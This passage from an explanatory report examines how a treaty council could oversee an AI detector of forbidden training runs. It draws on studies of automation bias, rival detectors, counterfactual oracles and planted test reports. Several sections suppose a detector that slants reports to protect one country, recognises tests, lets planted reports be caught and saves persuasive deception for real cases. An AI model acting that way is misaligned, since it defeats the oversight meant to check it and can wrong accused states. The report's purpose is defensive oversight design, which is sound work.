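| AI with a forcing design | 48% | 27% |

Forcing helped, but people still did much worse than they would have with no AI. Across all questions, the two groups with AI found the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%), so forcing probably also led people to reject some good suggestions.

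The benefit of judging first can fade once people see the AI's assessment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43% were right. Ten of these 74 people adopted the AI's verdict, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. Council members who became unsure in the same way might abstain, which could change the result.

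A council could therefore record both judgements. Members would vote privately on the measurements, read the detector's verdict and vote again, giving a written reason for any change. The difference between the two votes would show how much the verdict had influenced them. The verdict-only council described earlier could not do this, because its members have nothing to judge until the verdict arrives.

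Forcing designs don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people tend to find the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. That is a serious drawback for a clerk with hundreds of cases, but less so for a council with 20 reports a year.

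### Warnings and accountability

Warnings are easy to add, but their effect is unreliable. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to sort fictional tissue samples by their main colour. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for one type of sample, which made up a sixth of the total. In the first experiment, people who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of those samples, compared with 20% for people who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct and 29% for people who had read neither. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

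A third experiment, with 243 people, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. On the samples the AI got wrong, people who had its help and the warning made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had its help but no warning and only 4% for those without the AI. The warning had worked better in the second experiment, so it may be worth including, but a council shouldn't rely on it.

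How well accountability works depends on what people are accountable for. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in the earlier study of airline pilots, formal accountability had no significant effect.

Council members who fear blame for dismissing true reports would have to face equal blame for approving false ones, but many reports may never be proven true or false.

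Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes requiring decision-makers to state what would have changed each important decision, in a form that a third party can test. This requirement doesn't depend on knowing the truth. For example, a council might write that it would have dismissed a report if the site's backup meter had shown usage below the limit, and an auditor could then read the meter. A member who would have approved the report whatever its merits could invent a condition, but it might fail the auditor's check. Lumbroso supports the idea mostly with examples from personal experience, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a political body.

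### Explanations that make checking cheap

Asking the detector to explain its verdicts may help only when the explanations make those verdicts easy to check. In five experiments with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A report that points to one line in a power log meets that condition, but a long argument that a site's power use resembles a forbidden training run probably doesn't, because testing it could take an expert days.

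Cited sources make checking easier, but they can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then looked at an AI's answer and the sources it cited. They also rated whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

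These physicians had all committed to an answer first, so that step doesn't fully protect people against a wrong claim that seems well supported. The numbers are small, and the physicians may have judged sources as supportive partly because they already found the AI's answer convincing. Still, the AI had chosen the sources. If a detector likewise picks the evidence the council sees, a reference to real measurements could make a false accusation harder to reject.

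### More reviewers, fewer reports and more time

A second opinion makes people defer less to an AI, but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation relied less on bad advice but also ignored more good advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes relied less on bad advice without ignoring more good advice. But a council that trusts the detector too much may never ask, so a treaty might make a second review compulsory for severe penalties and optional otherwise. The reviewer also needs separate evidence, which the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches doesn't require.

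Limiting the number of reports would give members time to read each one. But if the council accepts only 20 reports a year and the detector chooses which 20 to send, the limit gives the detector more control over which cases members see. The detector could instead submit everything above a fixed threshold, and the council's staff could take the most serious cases first and fill the remaining places at random.

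A minimum reading time is easier to enforce. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the forced wait and the other forcing designs in their experiment. But waiting is pointless if the file contains nothing to check, and it can be dangerous if a forbidden training run will finish in the meantime.

### Random audits of unreported sites

None of these measures reveals a violator that the detector doesn't report. To find one, inspectors have to visit unreported sites. If 1% of those sites are hiding violations, the chance that 300 random inspections find at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes a large pool of sites and inspections that never miss a violation. If inspectors recognise only half the violations they encounter, the chance falls to about 78%, and they need about 600 visits to get back to 95%.

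The number of inspections needed depends mainly on how rare violations are, so a treaty covering fewer sites doesn't need proportionately fewer inspections. In a large pool, a 95% chance of finding at least one violator takes 59 inspections when 5% of sites are hiding violations, but almost 3,000 when 0.1% are. If the detector in the running example hides five violators among 995 unreported sites, 300 random inspections have about an 83% chance of finding at least one. That is nearly a third of the sites, almost all of them innocent. The council could spread the inspections over several years, but violators would then have longer to finish their work.

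Audits also deter cheating and help estimate how many violations the detector misses. If inspectors visit 300 sites a year at random, a violator has a 30% chance of a visit that year even if the detector never reports it. If those visits find three violations, the best estimate is that about ten of the 995 unreported sites are in violation, though the true number could easily be half or double that.

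Neither the detector nor any government should be able to predict which sites will be drawn. Each government could seal a random number in an envelope, and officials could open the envelopes together and add the numbers to select the sites. The result would be unpredictable as long as at least one government chose its number at random and kept it secret.

Inspectors also shouldn't know which sites the detector has reported. In a German breast-screening programme, some radiologists used a list designed for faster reading to go through all the scans an AI had tagged as normal in one batch, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This was partly for convenience, and they may have read the scans just as carefully. But an inspector who knows that the detector hasn't reported a site might inspect it less carefully,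 so the treaty should require reported and unreported sites to be mixed in the same schedule.

### Rival detectors

Another remedy for selection is to let distrustful parties each build a detector. As the theory of competing informants suggests, a detector that wants to expose violators can undo the silence of one that wants to protect them. The value of a second detector depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each reports 90% of violators and 1% of compliant sites in the running example. The expected results are:

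| The council acts when | Errors are independent | Errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector reports a site | 9.9 violators, 19.7 innocent sites | 9 violators, 9.9 innocent sites |
| Both detectors report a site | 8.1 violators, 0.1 innocent sites | 9 violators, 9.9 innocent sites |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, the council could inspect a site when either detector reports it, but require both reports before imposing a penalty. A second detector that makes the same errors as the first adds only false reassurance, because the two always agree.

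Two detectors trained on the same data can be completely honest and still share a blind spot. If both were trained on the same record of past inspections, neither may detect a way of hiding computation that those inspections missed. Rival governments could collect their own data and use different sensors, but the operator of a secretive data centre may allow only one set of instruments.

### AI reviewers also defer

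The council could also use a separate AI to check the detector's work. This would be much cheaper than adding human experts, and the AI could read every file. But AI systems, like people, sometimes rely too much on machine output.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested 11 configurations of language models from four companies on a similar job. The models looked for security flaws in code, with notes from an automated analysis tool. Some notes were false. A *false assurance* described a safety check that the code didn't contain, and a *false alarm* claimed that an existing check was missing. The models could have caught both by reading the code.

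False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The human analysts likewise missed more threats after an AI had cleared the emails. False alarms never significantly reduced the models' accuracy and often improved it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. An AI reviewer might therefore protect innocent sites fairly well but fail to notice when the detector wrongly clears a guilty one. The pattern held on average across models from different companies, so using a reviewer model from another company might not solve the problem.

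Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. The best instruction in early tests failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Verifying each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes had failed worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The people who give an AI reviewer its instructions can mislead it too. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that biased statements from simulated patients made six language models much less accurate. Changing the prompt did little to prevent this, but adding a second model designed for reasoning restored most of the lost accuracy.

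An AI reviewer is most useful if it checks the detector's all-clears one claim at a time against the original measurements. The council should test the reviewer on false all-clears as well as false accusations.

### Report formats, raw evidence and replies

A fixed form leaves less room for slanted wording. It could require every report to give the measurement, its margin of error, the chance of a violation as a number, any missing data and a list of what the detector did not examine. The report on Site 417 would then have to mention the nine missing hours and the 6% margin of error, whichever conclusion its wording favored.

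The form should probably leave out any recommended action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to men in a mental health crisis. A deliberately biased AI suggested the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it recommended an action, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for these men as for others, but their decisions showed no significant bias when it only flagged a risk of violence.

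Good advice also has less influence when the AI gives a flag instead of a recommendation. An unbiased AI's recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would call by about 2.7, compared with 1.6 for a flag. That loss seems acceptable for a council that has time to work out its own response.

The most restrictive report format would limit the detector to a list of permitted answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls such a system a *low-bandwidth oracle*. An AI that can answer only "yes" or "no" has very little room to manipulate its readers. Used alone, this restriction would create a verdict-only council, so members also need to read the raw measurements directly from the instruments, without relying on the detector to select them. They should see the measurements before the detector's answer, since people gave a negative summary more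 weight when they read it before the evidence.

A right of reply can supply information that the form leaves out. The operators of Site 417 would certainly mention the regional power cut, and neighbouring sites could confirm it. But an accused state has no reason to correct a report that makes a real breach look trivial, so other states should also be able to comment on the same measurements. Replies take time, and a guilty state might use them to delay a decision, so there is reason to set a deadline.

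### Rewarding accuracy instead of influence

Formats limit what a detector can write, but training it on the council's approval still gives it an incentive to persuade. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* would remove this incentive by basing the reward only on answers that nobody reads.

For a treaty detector, the design might work like this:

1. The detector estimates the probability that a site has broken the limit.
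2. A random process withholds, say, 5% of these estimates from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
3. For a withheld estimate, an automatic system waits until an inspection establishes the truth, then rewards the detector for accuracy.
4. For every other estimate, the reward is zero. The council reads the estimate only after the detector's session has ended.

Since the detector doesn't know in advance which estimates will be withheld, it has to make all of them accurate. In symbols, its reward is

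*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the estimate is withheld and 0 otherwise, *F* is the truth (1 for a violation and 0 for compliance), *o* is the estimate, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². If the chance of a violation is really 48%, an estimate of 0.48 has an expected score of about −0.25, while an exaggerated 0.90 has an expected score of about −0.43. The exaggeration might alarm the council, but the detector gains nothing from that.

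Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published predictions affected profits, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction. Its predictions were less accurate when people did see them, as intended.

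The idea has limits for treaty enforcement. Somebody has to establish the truth about the withheld cases without seeing the estimates, which requires inspections that would happen regardless of what the estimates were. Random audits could provide them, but the scoring system must also be impossible to manipulate. An inspection may settle how much computing a site used, but not whether an ambiguous project counts as forbidden. The detector would also learn only from the withheld cases, and the council would lose its warnings about those sites. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids that loss by withholding estimates only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

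The design also conflicts somewhat with using rival detectors. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might anticipate that people will read the second one's answer. This matters less when the question is about a past event that no answer can change. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead rewards rival predictors at each other's expense, so that each does best by being honest even when people read the predictions. So far the method has worked in theory and in a toy environment, on the assumption that the predictors have the same information.

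A more basic limit is that the argument assumes the AI tries to maximise the reward its developers chose. If training has given the detector some other aim, such as protecting one country, it could still slant its reports. The counterfactual design therefore protects better against a detector that would learn to persuade than against one that already has a reason to deceive.

### Planting false reports

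All these measures could fail, so the council needs to measure its catch rate, the share of wrong reports it rejects. Airports also need to measure how often screeners catch threats, but real bombs are extremely rare. Their screening software therefore inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals the test. A treaty body could plant false violation reports among the real ones in the same way.

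If an independent office plants 20 false reports and the council rejects 15, the measured catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If the council rejected 30 out of 30, the office could be about 95% confident that the true rate was above 90%. A council that normally receives 20 reports a year might need several years to complete that many tests without disrupting its real work.

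The office should vary the errors it plants, because people who catch a wrong digit may miss a misapplied definition. It should also plant some true reports, because otherwise a council could score perfectly by rejecting everything. These reports would be based on mock violations at sites whose governments have agreed to take part. The accused government would have to know about the test and respond as it would to a real charge. The office would have to reveal the test before anyone imposed a penalty. Frequent tests would keep members alert, but might also make them too suspicious of real reports.

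An AI detector that can recognise tests weakens the measurement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the detector helps to write the planted reports, it could make them easy to catch and save its most persuasive writing for a real deception. A council that rejects 90% of planted reports might reject only 30% of real deceptive ones. The chance of a deceptive report getting through would then be 70%, seven times the 10% that the tests suggested. The detector could also report every mock violation while hiding real ones.

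The office can reduce the problem by keeping the detector away from the planted reports and having a different AI write the most convincing false accusations it can. The office could also stage mock violations in real data centres with real computing work, so that there are fewer signs of a test. The tests may still be easier than a real deception, so a good result is only modest evidence that the human check works, while a poor result is strong evidence that it is weak.

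### Starting with steps that can be undone

Since some wrong reports will get through, the first response should do little lasting harm if it is a mistake. Suppose acting against an innocent site costs *L*, and failing to act against a guilty one costs *B*. If the chance of guilt is *p*, acting is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must be greater than

*L* / (*L* + *B*)

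A two-week pause in a site's work, with an inspection, might do 1 unit of harm if the site is innocent, while letting a violator continue might do 9. The council should then order the pause when the chance of guilt is above 10%. For sanctions, punishing an innocent state might do 9 units of harm, and waiting to punish a guilty one only 1, because the pause has already stopped the forbidden work. The threshold for sanctions is then 90%. Harms of these sizes would justify the two thresholds applied to Site 417.

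The pause gives inspectors time to collect evidence that did not come from the detector, and gives the accused state time to reply. By the time the council considers a penalty, its decision may no longer depend mainly on the original report.

With a low threshold, a biased detector could repeatedly interrupt one country's work with weak accusations. A common fund could compensate innocent sites, and the treaty could limit how often the council can pause the same site without finding a violation. Each pause should also end automatically unless the council votes to extend it, so that members who do nothing don't prolong a mistake. This would not apply to a site that refuses to admit the inspectors, since it could otherwise escape scrutiny by waiting two weeks.
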